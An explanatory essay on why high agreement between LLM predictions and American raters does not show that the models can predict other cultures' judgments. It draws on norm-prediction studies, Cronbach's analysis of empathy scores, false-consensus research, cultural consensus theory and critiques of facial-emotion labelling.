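# When AI predictions of human judgment are graded by people from the culture the AI learned from

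## What agreement with human raters can and cannot show

Large language models (LLMs) are the AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. They learn from large amounts of written text, and much of what people want from them depends on predicting human opinion, such as whether a joke will offend, whether an email sounds rude, or which of two answers a reader will prefer. Researchers measure this ability by describing a situation to a model, asking how people will judge it, and comparing the prediction with real people's judgments. These people are called raters, and the population they come from is called the rater pool.

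In many of these tests, the raters are Americans or people from similar countries, who also wrote a disproportionate share of the text the models learned from. A model may therefore score high because it can work out what a given group of people thinks, or because it has a cultural prior that the raters happen to share. A cultural prior is an answer the model gives by default because that answer is usual in the culture it learned from. You can't tell which explanation is right from the score alone, and the difference matters when someone uses the model outside that culture.

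### A phone call on a bus

*AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) tested how well several LLMs could predict people's ratings of everyday behaviour. It used 555 scenarios, each pairing one of 37 behaviours with one of 15 places, such as talking on the phone on a bus. The raters were 555 people in the United States, recruited through Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. Each person rated 50 scenarios from 0 (extremely inappropriate) to 9 (extremely appropriate), so each scenario got about 40 ratings. The researchers treated the average of these ratings as the correct answer. They then asked the LLMs to imagine a number of people from the United States rating the same scenario and to estimate the average.

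Some researchers ask a model to estimate what a named population thinks. Others ask for the model's own answer ("how acceptable is this?") and compare it with the raters' answers. If the raters are American, a model that defaults to American views could do well on both tasks with the same answers.

The populations that supply too much of the text AI learns from are usually called WEIRD: Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic. The label comes from *The weirdest people in the world?* (2010), a review in which Joseph Henrich, Steven Heine and Ara Norenzayan objected that behavioural scientists kept making broad claims about human psychology after studying only people from such societies. In *Which Humans?*, Atari, Xue and colleagues make the same objection to claims that LLMs are "human-like". They point out that people outside WEIRD societies are less likely to be literate,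 to be online, or to produce text that AI companies can easily collect.

### How the scores work

When a question has two possible answers, the score can be the percentage of items on which the model picks the answer most raters picked. For numerical ratings, two measures are common, and they can give conflicting results.

Correlation, written r, measures whether two lists of numbers rise and fall together. It is 1 when they rise together along a straight line, 0 when they have no straight-line relationship, and −1 when one falls along a straight line as the other rises. Atari and colleagues gave one of OpenAI's GPT models questions from the World Values Survey, which polls people in dozens of countries on topics such as politics, religion and family. Across 49 countries, the model's resemblance to a country's people had a strong negative correlation (r = −.70) with that country's cultural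 distance from the United States. The model tended to resemble people less the more their culture differed from American culture.

Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average gap between a model's predictions and the human averages, ignoring whether each prediction is too high or too low. An MAE of zero means that every prediction matches the human average. If raters give phone calls a 4 on a bus, a 2 at the movies and a 7 in the park, and a model predicts 2, 0 and 5, the MAE is 2 points because every prediction is 2 points too low. The correlation is still a perfect 1, because the predictions rise and fall by the same amounts as the ratings.

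This happens in a milder form with real models. In the American study, GPT-5 had a higher R², the square of the correlation, than the older GPT-4.5 (0.91 against 0.89), but also a larger average error (0.81 points against 0.68). Which model is better at predicting American norms depends on whether you need the ranking or the actual number.

Forty people are a small sample, and another forty would produce a slightly different average, so even a model that was exactly right about the whole population would slightly miss the measured averages. The noise ceiling is the highest agreement any predictor could reach given that inconsistency. For correlations, *Rho-Perfect* (Cumlin, 2026) defines it as the correlation between a perfect predictor and the human ratings.

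Researchers can estimate a ceiling on how well a model could predict ratings by splitting the raters into two halves and checking how well the halves agree. Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling (2026) did this in *Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms*, using a survey of 90 societies, and found a ceiling of .90 for predicting differences between societies. Squaring that gives .81, so roughly a fifth of the measured variation between societies was noise from who happened to answer. A model with a correlation of .85 would be close to the ceiling, which is why some researchers correct their scores for noisy ratings.

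A noise ceiling applies only to the population its raters come from. Close agreement between two groups of forty Americans is good evidence about American judgments. A model could reach the ceiling set by those Americans and still predict Japanese judgments very poorly.

### Three claims people rest on a high score

The modest claim is that the model matches this rater pool. A more ambitious claim is that it can predict populations whose judgments differ, so that asking about Japan gets you Japan's answer. And then there is the claim that it can predict how answers change when circumstances change: the caller is reporting an emergency, the bus is empty, a campaign against loud calls has just started, twenty years have gone by. (In an experiment, the average change that a message or intervention causes is the treatment effect.)

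Agreement with American raters can establish that a model matches Americans. It can do this without establishing either of the other two claims.

Matching Americans is often useful in itself. A transit agency in Ohio that wants to know which behaviours its passengers will find rude needs a model that predicts their judgments well, even if it would do badly in Osaka. By this standard the models do very well. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the American average than the ratings of any of the 555 participants. That comparison somewhat favours the model, since the participants were giving their own ratings and the model was predicting the average. But *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* describes a follow-up in which 320 people estimated American norms for the same 555 scenarios, and the LLMs still clearly beat the average person.

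Problems arise when researchers generalise from a model's agreement with human raters. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, discuss a common practice called "validate-then-simulate", in which researchers show that a model matches people in one setting, then use it in a related setting where nobody has collected human answers. The match in the first setting is real evidence, but how far it applies to the second depends on what produced the match.

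Eriksson and colleagues show that LLMs can closely match people's ratings within a society and still be poor at predicting how societies differ. They asked four LLMs to estimate how people in each of 90 societies would rate 150 everyday scenarios. Within a society, the correlation between estimates and survey averages was .83 to .87, depending on the model. They also tested, for each scenario, whether the models could tell which societies were more accepting of it and which were less. That correlation averaged only .23 to .33, against the ceiling of .90. The models' estimates also differed between societies less than half as much as the survey averages did.

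Both results can be true because they measure different things. The within-society correlation mostly measures whether a model knows, for example, that shouting at a funeral is worse than talking at a party. Almost every society agrees about that, so a model can score well on Japan while knowing little that is specific to Japan. A good score in a second country is therefore weaker evidence than it seems, unless you know how much the two countries disagree.

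The same paper includes a test of change over time. An earlier survey had covered 120 of the scenarios in 26 of the societies two decades before, so the researchers asked each model for two estimates, one for the present and one for twenty years earlier. The models got the direction of change right for 46% to 65% of scenarios, while guessing "more permissive" every time would have scored 56%. Ten of the scenarios involved listening to music on headphones, which became far more normal as the devices spread. Without those ten, the correlation between predicted and measured change was about zero for three of the models and .35 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The two surveys sampled different people, so some of the measured change may not be a change in norms. Still, most of the four models were poor at predicting which way opinion had moved, even though all four had correlated above .8 with the survey within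 societies.

### Ninety out of a hundred

Suppose a model answers 100 "acceptable or not?" questions and picks the same answer as most American raters on 90 of them. Two hypotheses could explain how it did this.

Hypothesis A is a flexible model that predicts, with 90% accuracy, the judgments of whichever population you ask about. Hypothesis B is an American-answer model that gives the usual American answer 90% of the time, whatever population you name.

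Under both hypotheses you'd expect a score of 90 with American raters. The standard way to weigh such evidence is the likelihood ratio, the probability of the result if A is true divided by its probability if B is true. Here the two probabilities are the same, so the ratio is 1. If you thought before the test that there was a 20% chance the model was flexible, your estimate should still be 20% afterwards. Adding more American raters or more questions for them doesn't help.

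Now suppose the model is applied to a country where the majority answers 30 of the 100 questions differently from the American majority. These 30 questions are the divergent items.

| Items | Flexible model (A) | American-answer model (B) |
|---|---|---|
| All 100, American raters | 90 | 90 |
| 70 items where both countries agree | 63 | 63 |
| 30 divergent items, other country's raters | 27 | 3 |
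| All 100, other country's raters | 90 | 66 |

The American-answer model gets 63 of the 70 shared items right, since the American answer is also the local answer there. On the 30 divergent items, it is right only when it misses the American answer, which happens one time in ten. With two options, each miss gives the local answer, so the model gets 3 of these items right by accident.

On the divergent items the gap is 27 against 3, but a reader who saw only the total of 66 out of 100 might conclude that the model is just somewhat worse at predicting judgments in this country.

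Each correct answer on a divergent item has probability 0.9 under A and 0.1 under B, so it favours the flexible model by 9 to 1. A wrong answer on one favours the American-answer model by the same factor. A correct answer on a shared item has probability 0.9 under both, so it favours neither. If the errors are independent, these ratios multiply, so two correct answers on divergent items favour the flexible model by 81 to 1, and three by 729 to 1. The expected result of 27 correct answers and 3 wrong ones favours it by 9 to the power of 24 (about 8 followed by 22 zeros) to 1.

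The figure of 9 to the power of 30 overstates the evidence, because errors are rarely independent. If the 30 divergent items are three behaviours, each in ten situations, and the model gets each behaviour right or wrong as a block, then a perfect 30 out of 30 amounts to three hits, for 729 to 1. That is still decent evidence, but far weaker. Eriksson and colleagues' data had this structure, with 15 behaviours in ten situations each, so as a check they redid their main analysis with whole behaviours as the unit.

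Testing a second model doesn't fully solve the problem either, because two models that share errors provide less evidence than two independent sources. Strimling and colleagues found that models from different companies tended to err in the same direction on the same American scenarios, with correlations between their errors of .29 to .60.

A real model could also fall between A and B. One that switched to the local answer on half of the divergent items, and otherwise gave the American one, would get about 15 of the 30. The 90-society results look more like this sort of partial adjustment than like either extreme. There is also some sign of an American default. When Eriksson and colleagues left out the name of the society, three of the four models gave ratings closest to their own estimates for the United States, and for the fourth the United States came second. Those ratings were not especially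 close to what surveyed Americans had said, so the default resembles the models' estimates of American answers more than the actual answers.

The same arithmetic applies to changes in circumstances. If some event flips the majority answer on 5 of the 100 questions, a model that tracks the change still scores 90, while one that ignores it scores 86. That difference would be hard to notice in a headline score.

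Good overall accuracy can therefore hide errors in the comparison a researcher wants to make. Hullman and colleagues cite a simulation in which LLM labels were 90% accurate, but a standard statistical analysis using them gave an estimate with a bias of roughly 30%. The 95% confidence intervals contained the true value about 40% of the time instead of 95%. This happens when the errors are correlated with the variable under study. The American-answer model is an extreme case. Its mistakes about the other country are concentrated on the divergent items, so a researcher who used it to compare the two countries would find hardly any difference.

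### Stereotypes and survey tables

Testing models on items where the two countries' answers differ is a big improvement, because it rules out a model that only ever gives the American answer. But a model that has memorised things about the other country could still pass.

Talking on a mobile phone on a bus is one example. Campbell (2007), in *Perceptions of Mobile Phone Use in Public Settings*, asked students in Hawaii to rate how socially acceptable this was in various places, on a scale from 1 to 5. For a bus, students from the US mainland averaged 3.44 and students from Sweden 3.50, while students from Japan averaged 2.53, below the midpoint of 3. There were only 39 students from Japan, and they had lived in Hawaii for two years on average, so their ratings are weak evidence about people in Japan. But if an average above or below the midpoint is taken as the group's majority answer, the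 bus is a divergent item.

Japan's norm for phone use on public transport is also well known. Campbell cites earlier research on how Japanese buses and trains came to adopt the norm "no voice, e-mail okay", with posters and recorded announcements to remind passengers. A model could have learned this from one sentence in a travel guide. It would then give the right answer for Japan and get its 9 to 1 result against the American-answer model, without being able to predict anything else about Japanese opinion.

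Published surveys make it even easier for a model to match human answers by learning them in training. *Specializing Large Language Models to Simulate Survey Response Distributions for Global Populations* (2025) turns World Values Survey results from 66 countries into a dataset for specialising models. One entry asks how someone from Andorra would describe their interest in politics, and the answer begins with 15.16% very interested and 29.02% somewhat interested. A model trained on this entry could reproduce those figures without being able to predict how Andorrans would answer other questions about politics.

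Hullman and colleagues describe research in which LLMs, prompted to answer as members of a demographic group, gave stereotyped answers, closer to what outsiders expected of the group than to what its members said about themselves. The title of *Silicon sampling answers with country-level assumptions, not individual attitudes* (2026), a study of simulated respondents ("silicon samples") using the European Social Survey, describes a similar problem. If a country-level assumption is correct about the majority, it will score well against majority answers but will poorly predict the answers of the many people in that country who disagree with the majority.

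This is hypothesis C, the memorising model. If stories or survey tables cover all 30 divergent items, it can get 27 right, the same as the flexible model, and the likelihood ratio between the two is again 1. To tell them apart, you need items that the memorised material doesn't cover. If 10 of the 30 are new questions, and the memorising model falls back on the American answer for those, it should get about 1 of the 10 right, while the flexible model should get 9.

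New questions could be ones that researchers wrote and put to people after the model's training data ends, or ones where the local majority's answer goes against the country's reputation. Such tests have been rare. According to Hullman and colleagues, a review of 53 studies comparing LLMs with human subjects found only one that compared LLM and human predictions on novel scenarios.

Memorised knowledge is still knowledge, and a travel guide is enough if you only want to avoid annoying people on a Japanese bus. But a model's success on the famous differences doesn't show that it will also get the obscure ones right, or that it will detect when an old answer has gone out of date.

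### When everyone agrees

This suspicion can be taken too far, because a cultural prior only causes errors where cultures differ, and they agree on many questions. If the other country in the example had differed on 3 items instead of 30, the American-answer model would have scored about 88, compared with 90 for the flexible model.

Broad agreement about everyday behaviour seems to be normal across societies. Eriksson and colleagues used a survey of 25,422 people in 90 societies as their benchmark. *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures*, which reports the survey's results, found that the relative appropriateness of the 150 scenarios was similar across societies and that the variation between societies was "relatively small". In Mälardalen University's *Global study reveals similarities and differences between everyday norms* (2025), Kimmo Eriksson,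 one of the lead researchers, says that "the most striking result is the high degree of consistency." People all over the world think you shouldn't listen to music on headphones at a funeral, for example, so a model that gives the American answer to that question for all 90 societies is correct.

Campbell's students show the same thing on a smaller scale. The five groups disagreed about taking calls on a bus, but all of them, including the Taiwanese students, who were the most tolerant of calls there, rated a cinema as the worst of the six places to take a call. So a model's identical answers for different countries don't prove that it is biased. Different answers don't prove cultural knowledge either. When Eriksson and colleagues prompted four models about four societies in those societies' own languages instead of English, the models' answers tended to differ more between societies, but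 in two of the models the extra differences matched the surveyed ones no better than the differences in English had.

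## Older research on people predicting other people

Psychologists ran into the same problem around 1950, when they tried to measure how well one person understands another. They asked one person (the judge) to predict how another (the target) would answer a questionnaire, and took close predictions as a sign of empathy, social sensitivity or skill at diagnosis. Within a few years, critics had shown that a judge could score well without knowing anything specific about the target.

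### Tests of empathy

Counsellors had a practical reason to want a test of empathy. If therapy depends on empathy, as the psychologist Carl Rogers argued, they could use such a test to rank applicants for training. Dymond (1949), in *A Scale for the Measurement of Empathic Ability*, tried one out on 53 students. After two students had spent a short time together, each rated themselves and the other on six traits, such as self-confidence and sense of humour, using a 5-point scale. Each also guessed how the other would rate himself and how the other would rate them. The closer a student's guesses came to the other student's real ratings, the higher the empathy score.

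You can do well on this test without any empathy. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Study of Cognitive Empathy and Empathic Accuracy* gives the example of a judge who believes that Harvard graduates are self-confident. If that prejudice is correct, the judge will rate a Harvard graduate accurately without having noticed anything about him. A judge will also look very empathetic if he and the person he is judging both tick the middle of every scale.

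Another way to score well is projection, which means giving your own answer as your prediction of someone else's. If a judge and the person being judged, the target, would give the same answer to 80 out of 100 yes-or-no questions, a judge who projects on every question gets 80 right. According to Bilash (1962), who reviewed these tests for a doctoral thesis, Hastorf and Bender found in 1952 that many high empathy scores came merely from the judge resembling the target. They proposed a "refined" score, which subtracted a measure of projection from the raw score.

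Bilash adds that Gage and Cronbach found several weaknesses in this correction in 1955. At the least, subtracting projection unfairly takes points from a judge who has correctly noticed that a target is like them. Judges who resemble their targets can reach the same answers by insight or by a habit of projecting, and no adjustment to the total score can separate the two.

### Cronbach's four components

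The most thorough criticism came from Lee Cronbach, a psychologist at the University of Illinois. Cronbach (1954) split a judge's error into four parts in *Processes Affecting "Understanding of Others" and "Assumed Similarity"*, a technical report that became a well-known journal article the next year.

Take the judge's prediction for one target on one item and subtract the target's real answer. Call this error e. Let m be the average of all the errors, m(target) the average error for one target, and m(item) the average error on one item. Then

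mean of e² = m² + mean of (m(target) − m)² + mean of (m(item) − m)² + mean of (e − m(target) − m(item) + m)²

Cronbach added up the errors over items instead of averaging them, which multiplies every term by the number of items but changes nothing else. His names for the four terms, in order, are:

- Elevation: the judge's predictions are too high or too low overall. This may only mean that the judge reads the words on the scale differently from other people.
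- Differential elevation: the judge is wrong about which targets give higher answers in general, or by how much.
- Stereotype accuracy: the judge is wrong about which items get higher answers from people in general, or by how much.
- Differential accuracy: the judge is wrong about the particular pattern of a target's answers, such as who is unusually friendly for someone so selfish.

Despite the word "accuracy" in two of the names, all four are errors, so smaller is better.

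Suppose three people rate themselves from 0 to 10 on three items, and a judge called Pat predicts their answers. Pat would rate herself 7, 5 and 3, and she assumes everyone else would give themselves the same ratings.

| | Friendly | Likes taking charge | Selfish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann's answers | 8 | 4 | 3 |
| Ben's answers | 7 | 7 | 4 |
| Cara's answers | 6 | 4 | 2 |
| Pat's prediction for each of them | 7 | 5 | 3 |

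Pat is never more than 2 points off, and her nine predictions correlate .84 with the real answers. A second judge, Quinn, knows exactly how the three people differ on every item but predicts every answer 2 points too high. A third, Max, predicts 5 every time.

| Judge | Elevation | Differential elevation | Stereotype accuracy | Differential accuracy | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
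| Pat | 0 | 0.67 | 0 | 0.44 | 1.11 |
| Quinn | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Max | 0 | 0.67 | 2.67 | 0.44 | 3.78 |

Pat can't tell Ann from Ben or Cara, yet she easily beats Quinn, who can. Her advantage over Max comes entirely from stereotype accuracy, which here means knowing that people more readily call themselves friendly than selfish. This is real knowledge about people in general, though not about Ann in particular, and Cronbach thought that differences in it were probably important.

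Cronbach used the components to criticize several published findings. Chowdhry and Newcomb had reported that group leaders were better than other members at estimating what percentage of the group would agree with various statements. Their score mixed elevation with stereotype accuracy, so the leaders might only have been using the right part of the percentage scale. Dymond had reported that accurate judges were also easy to judge. But a person who uses the scale in a typical way will make smaller elevation errors when judging others, and others will make smaller elevation errors when judging that person, even if they have never met.

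A similar artefact affected "assumed similarity", the closeness between a judge's predictions for other people and the judge's own answers. Some researchers had found that assumed similarity correlated with accuracy. Cronbach showed that the two scores share components and would therefore correlate even if everyone answered at random.

### Treating everyone alike

The algebra also led Cronbach to some awkward advice. Suppose a teacher estimates the IQs of a class. The real IQs have a standard deviation (a measure of spread) of 16, and the teacher gets the class average right. If the estimates have a standard deviation of s and correlate r with the real IQs, the mean squared error is

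s² + 16² − 2 × r × s × 16

The typical error is smallest when the spread of the teacher's estimates, s, equals the correlation, r, times 16, the spread of the real IQs. With a correlation of .4, the best spread is 6.4, which gives a typical error of 14.7 points. A teacher who gives every child the class average has a typical error of 16, and one who spreads the estimates as widely as the real IQs has a typical error of 17.5. The second teacher has some insight into the children but still does worse than the one who ignores the differences between them.

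Cronbach concluded that teachers who know little about their individual pupils should probably teach them all in the way that suits the typical pupil. He cited evidence from Gage that judges predicted a stranger's answers better when they described a typical member of the stranger's group than when they tried to describe the stranger as an individual.

Cronbach also tried his analysis on a small set of real data. Eight candidates for a job as interviewers at Cornell University had interviewed each other and then predicted each other's answers to questions such as how much at ease they had felt. The judges were good at predicting which items would get higher answers on average, with correlations of around .7, but generally poor at telling people apart. Some judges had consistently better differential accuracy than others, which looks like a skill. When Cronbach split differential accuracy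 into its components, the consistent part was how much each judge assumed that people differ (a reliability of .79, where 1 would be perfect consistency). The ability to pick out who would score higher on an item had a reliability of only .18. With eight people, this is little more than an illustration, but it shows how cautiously assuming that people differ little can look like insight into them.

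These criticisms discredited research on empathic accuracy for some time. When it revived, William Ickes and others used a different method. They filmed two people talking, had each write down what they had been thinking and feeling at various moments, and had each guess the other's thoughts. Independent raters then compared the guesses with the reports. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, people's accuracy on this test is only about 25% to 35%. A good score is much harder to get by projecting when the answer is a specific thought instead of a number from 1 to 5.

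### Your own answer as evidence

Ross, Greene and House (1977), in *The "False Consensus Effect"*, thought that people who used Pat's method were making a mistake. In their best-known study, they asked Stanford students to walk around campus wearing a sandwich board that read "Eat at Joe's" or "Repent", and to estimate what percentage of their fellow students would agree to do it. Students who agreed gave higher estimates than students who refused. Both groups were estimating the same percentage, so at least one of them had to be wrong.

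Robyn Dawes replied in 1989 that being wrong is not the same as reasoning badly. Krueger and Clement (1994), in *The Truly False Consensus Effect*, set out his argument with an urn of red and blue chips. If every mixture of colours is equally likely, your best estimate before you draw is that 50% of the chips are blue. Drawing a blue chip makes the mostly blue urns more likely and rules out the all-red one. The best estimate after n draws, of which k were blue, is

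(k + 1) / (n + 2)

One blue chip therefore moves the estimate from 50% to 67%, and one red chip moves it to 33%. Your own answer to a question is also a sample of one. A student who would wear the board and one who would refuse are like people who drew different chips, so if neither knows anything else, their estimates of how many students would wear it should differ by 33 percentage points.

The Society for Personality and Social Psychology (SPSP) describes a group of college students, 30% of whom believed in aliens with advanced technology. The believers thought that about 60% of their peers agreed with them. That was about twice the true figure, but less than the 67% that Dawes's formula would give them. Projection misleads people who don't know they are in a minority, however sensibly they reason, but it works for most people on most questions because most people are in the majority.

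Hoch (1987), in *Perceived Consensus and Predictive Accuracy*, tested whether people project their own attitudes onto others too much. He had people predict the attitudes of their spouse, their average fellow graduate student, or the average married American consumer. Overall, 65% would have been more accurate if they had given their own attitudes more weight. They seemed to have trouble finding other useful information about the target and using it consistently, so their own attitudes were often the best clue they had.

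The share of people who projected too much depended heavily on whom they were predicting. It was 16% for fellow students, 24% for spouses, and 63% for consumers. Projecting helped people predict others like themselves but hurt their predictions of a much broader population.

Krueger and Clement also found over-projection when they asked about a broad population. They had 122 students at Brown University say whether they agreed with 40 statements from a personality questionnaire, then estimate how many American adults would agree. For every statement, students who agreed with it gave a higher average estimate than students who didn't. That alone would be compatible with Dawes. But when Krueger and Clement compared the estimates with the real percentages, they found that students also tended to overestimate agreement with the statements they endorsed, relative to the others. Neither warning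 the students about this bias nor showing them the right answer after each estimate removed it.

In another experiment, Krueger and Clement described the sandwich-board study to students and gave them more and more information about what others had done. Hearing about one Stanford student who had agreed to wear the board barely changed their estimates of how many students would agree. After hearing about 20 randomly chosen students who had all agreed, those who would have worn it estimated 67%, and those who wouldn't estimated 52%. Under the formula, both groups should have estimated around 90% or higher, and their estimates should have differed by less than 5 points.

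People gave a lot of weight to their own answer and very little to someone else's, although each is a sample of one. So they may arrive at roughly the estimate Dawes recommends without reasoning as he describes.

Projecting your own answer onto a group makes sense when you have little other information and, as far as you know, you could be any member of that group. Your answer should count for less as you learn how other members answered. If you have good reason to think the group differs from you on this question, your answer may be useless or even evidence for the opposite.

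People seem to project their own views onto others less when the difference between them is obvious. The psychologist David Kenny reanalysed a study of group discussions about smoking and found a correlation for assumed similarity of .77 when smokers and non-smokers judged members of their own group, and .12 when they judged the other group. But these people knew who smoked, and smoking was the topic. A judge who doesn't know that a group differs on some question has no reason to make this adjustment.

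### Agreement as knowledge

Cronbach could check predictions against the targets' real answers, but anthropologists often don't have a set of correct answers to check against. When James Boster studied what the Aguaruna people of the Amazon knew about manioc, a root crop, he walked people through gardens and asked them to name each plant. The people who agreed most with everyone else were the most likely to give the same names when he tested them again. Boster concluded that agreement was a sign of knowledge.

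Romney, Weller and Batchelder (1986), in *Culture as Consensus*, turned this idea into a mathematical model called cultural consensus theory. Each person (the informant) has a competence, D, which is the probability that they know the culture's answer to a question. If they don't know it, they guess at random among L options. Two informants can match because both know the answer, because one knows it and the other guesses it, or because both guess and happen to pick the same option. Adding up these probabilities gives

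probability of a match = D1D2 + (1 − D1D2) / L

If both informants have a competence of 0.8 and the questions are true-or-false, both know the answer 64% of the time. They match by luck on half of the remaining 36%, so they should match on 82% of the questions.

You can also use the formula to work out people's competence from how often their answers match. If two informants match on 82% of true-or-false questions, D1D2 must be 0.64. Both could have a competence of 0.8, or one could have 1 and the other 0.64. You can find out by adding a third informant. If the third matches each of the first two on 66% of the questions, then D1D3 and D2D3 are both 0.32, and the only solution is 0.8, 0.8 and 0.4. Once you know everyone's competence, you can estimate the most likely answer to each question by giving more weight to the people who know more.

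Romney and colleagues gave 41 students 40 true-or-false general-knowledge questions, then estimated each student's competence using only how often the students' answers matched one another's. The estimates correlated .93 with the students' real scores. The method also recovered the correct answer to 39 of the 40 questions, and to 37 when it used only four of the students, two of whom scored poorly.

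The question it missed was whether the star of *Spartacus* had the last name Burton. Most of the students thought he did, but the star was Kirk Douglas. The theory assumes that people who don't know an answer guess independently, so when many people share a wrong belief, their agreement counts as knowledge. In the extreme case, two students who copy every answer from the same neighbour will match on every question, and the formula will give both a competence of 1 however badly the neighbour did.

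The theory also assumes that all the informants share one answer key. Romney and colleagues tested this with data from a town in Guatemala, where Weller had asked people to classify 27 diseases. If there is a single key, one statistical factor should account for most of the pattern in whose answers match. When people classified the diseases as contagious or not, the largest factor accounted for 69% of the variation and the next for 8%. When they classified each disease as needing "hot" or "cold" medicine, the two largest factors accounted for 23% and 20%. Romney and colleagues concluded that the townspeople shared one set of beliefs about contagion, but not about hot and cold medicine.

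A shared belief can be false. Of the 24 informants, 17 said that polio was not contagious. This is medically wrong, but it was the majority view in the town, and anthropologists use this method to learn the local view.

A third assumption is that all questions are equally hard. In simulations, Romney and colleagues found that even fairly large violations of this assumption did little harm. But they found the method very sensitive to informants who confidently "know" the wrong answer.

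Someone from another culture can look like such an informant. Suppose a town's residents all have a competence of 0.8, and a newcomer has a competence of 0.8 in the culture she grew up in. The two cultures' answers differ on 30 of 100 true-or-false questions. She matches a resident 82% of the time on the 70 questions where the cultures agree and 18% of the time on the other 30, or about 63% overall. Applying the formula in reverse to that match rate gives her a competence of 0.32. An anthropologist who relied on that number would give her answers little weight, although she knows as much about her own culture as the residents know about theirs.

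The check for a single answer key wouldn't reveal the problem, because the newcomer's answers match the residents' about as often as a badly informed resident's would. A second newcomer from the same place would provide a clue, because the two newcomers would match each other about 82% of the time, while two residents with a competence of 0.32 should match only 55% of the time.

### A language model as the judge

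When a language model predicts human ratings, in Cronbach's terms the model is the judge, the populations are the targets and the questions are the items. A test that uses only American raters has one target. The average error for that target equals the overall average error, so differential elevation and differential accuracy are both zero by definition. The score can contain only elevation and stereotype accuracy, and even a perfect score does not show whether the model can tell one population from another.

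The survey of 90 societies had enough targets to separate these abilities. The models' high correlations within societies are close to what Pat achieved by saying the same thing about everyone. Their much lower correlations between societies measure how well they distinguished one society from another.

Cronbach's rule about spread also suggests a more charitable reading of that study's finding that the models understated the differences between societies. With a correlation of about .3 between predicted and real differences, the predictions with the smallest squared error would have only about three tenths of the real spread. Widening the predictions to match the real spread would make them less accurate unless the models also got better at predicting which societies differ.

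Dawes's argument applies less directly to a model, which is not a random member of any population. Still, if a model learned mostly from American text, its default answer should be reasonable evidence about Americans and weaker evidence about people whose views the text seldom recorded. The people predicting consumers in Hoch's study had a similar problem, and more than half of them relied too much on their own attitudes.

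Consensus theory gives less reason to trust agreement between models, since even models from different companies tend to share errors. Five models that learned the same mistaken belief from the same websites could all agree on it, much as the students did about *Spartacus*.

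## Reading emotion from faces

You can check a judge's predictions of someone's questionnaire answers against the real ones, but a photograph of a stranger's face usually comes with no answers from the stranger. Researchers instead ask raters what the face expresses, then either train a machine to reproduce the raters' replies or treat the most common reply as correct.

*Context Reconsidered* (Barrett, 2022) includes a close-up of a woman with a furrowed brow, pinched eyes and a gaping mouth, who looks terrified. The woman is Serena Williams, who has just beaten her sister Venus at the 2008 US Open. A machine that learned from people's guesses about such close-ups would probably call her terrified too. If most raters made the same guess, a test would mark that wrong answer as correct.

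### Six million videos

In *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide*, Cowen and Keltner (2020) asked whether people in different parts of the world make the same faces in the same situations. With four researchers at Google, they collected about 6 million YouTube videos from 144 countries. That was too many to label by hand, so they used neural networks, which are programs that learn patterns from examples.

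The first network labelled facial expressions. To train it, the researchers had English-speaking raters in India watch 186,744 clips, each one to three seconds long, and choose emotion words to describe the faces. The raters made 273,599 ratings, according to Scientific American's *A Smile at a Wedding and a Cheer at a Soccer Game*. That is about one and a half ratings per clip, so more than half of the clips had only one rater. Training on so many clips would mostly average out individual raters' quirks, but not quirks that all the raters shared.

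The finished network used 16 labels, ranging from familiar emotions such as anger and sadness to states such as awe, doubt and triumph. The raters had chosen from a longer list, but the researchers dropped some words, such as "love", because kissing affected when raters chose it, and "ecstasy", because closed eyes did.

A second network used the images in 3 million of the videos to sort them into 653 contexts, such as weddings, weight lifting and fireworks. The researchers then ran the expression network on the same videos and measured how strongly each expression was associated with each context in each of 12 world regions.

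The second network could see people's faces. If it had learned that beaming people are often at weddings, it might have labelled a video a wedding because someone in it was beaming, which would make the link between beaming and weddings an artefact. So the researchers repeated the analysis on another 3 million videos with a third network, which assigned contexts using only the words that accompanied each video. This network distinguished 1,953 contexts.

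The links between expressions and contexts were similar in this second analysis but slightly less consistent across regions. Alan Cowen, the lead author, told Scientific American that he had expected this, since a video's description is a less accurate guide to its context than the video itself. Hiding the faces could also have caused some of the drop. But the links that remained can't have been created by the network using faces, because it was never given any.

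The main result was that these links were 70% preserved across the 12 regions. Each region's links can be put in a table, with the 16 expressions down the side, the 653 contexts along the top, and the strength of each link in the cells. About 70% of the variation among the cells followed a pattern the regions shared. People tended to look awed at fireworks, doubtful at protests and pained when lifting weights. On average, a region's table resembled the mean of all 12, often more closely than it resembled a neighbouring region's.

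The 70% describes how similar the links between facial expressions and situations were across cultures. It doesn't mean that 30% of expressions are unique to particular cultures. In the university's announcement, Yasmin Anwar of UC Berkeley made a different claim, writing that people from different cultures "share about 70 percent of the facial expressions" they use in different situations.

### Barrett's objection

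In a commentary that accompanied the study, Barrett called its use of videos and contexts a step forward but objected to how the expression network got its labels. One group of English-speaking Indians labeled the expressions, the network learned those labels, and the researchers applied them to faces from all over the world. Nobody asked people in Brazil or Kenya how they would read the faces in videos from their own countries. In *Context Reconsidered*, Barrett calls this "ethnocentrism embedded in code".

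The word list came from researchers in the United States, but the raters weren't American. Still, one rater pool supplied the answers for everyone.

The second part of the objection concerns the word list. Raters could choose from 29 emotion words, plus "neutral" and "unsure". They couldn't answer "scowling", which describes a movement without interpreting it. Barrett argues in Scientific American's *Facial Expressions Do Not Reveal Emotions* that the study therefore confused movements with their meanings from the start.

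Giving people a list of words to choose from seems to make them agree more. Barrett cites a review of emotion-recognition studies, 95% of which had participants choose from a set of options. Participants in Western countries gave the expected answer about 85% of the time, and those in cultures less similar to the United States about 72%. When people can describe a face in their own words, their answers vary far more. They may describe a scowling person as sad, hungry, concentrating or trying to avoid company.

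The format of a test can even teach people the expected answers. In one experiment that Barrett describes, Americans, Chinese participants and Hadza hunter-gatherers matched invented vocal sounds to emotions they had no word for. All three groups chose the intended sounds more often than chance.

However, a score of 72% is far above the 17% that guessing among six options would give, so people in very different places do share a lot. In an earlier study of photographs, Cowen and Keltner also found no statistical difference between answers chosen from a list of 31 words and answers given in a box where people could type and pick from 600 terms. All 600 were emotion terms, though, so "hungry" was still unavailable.

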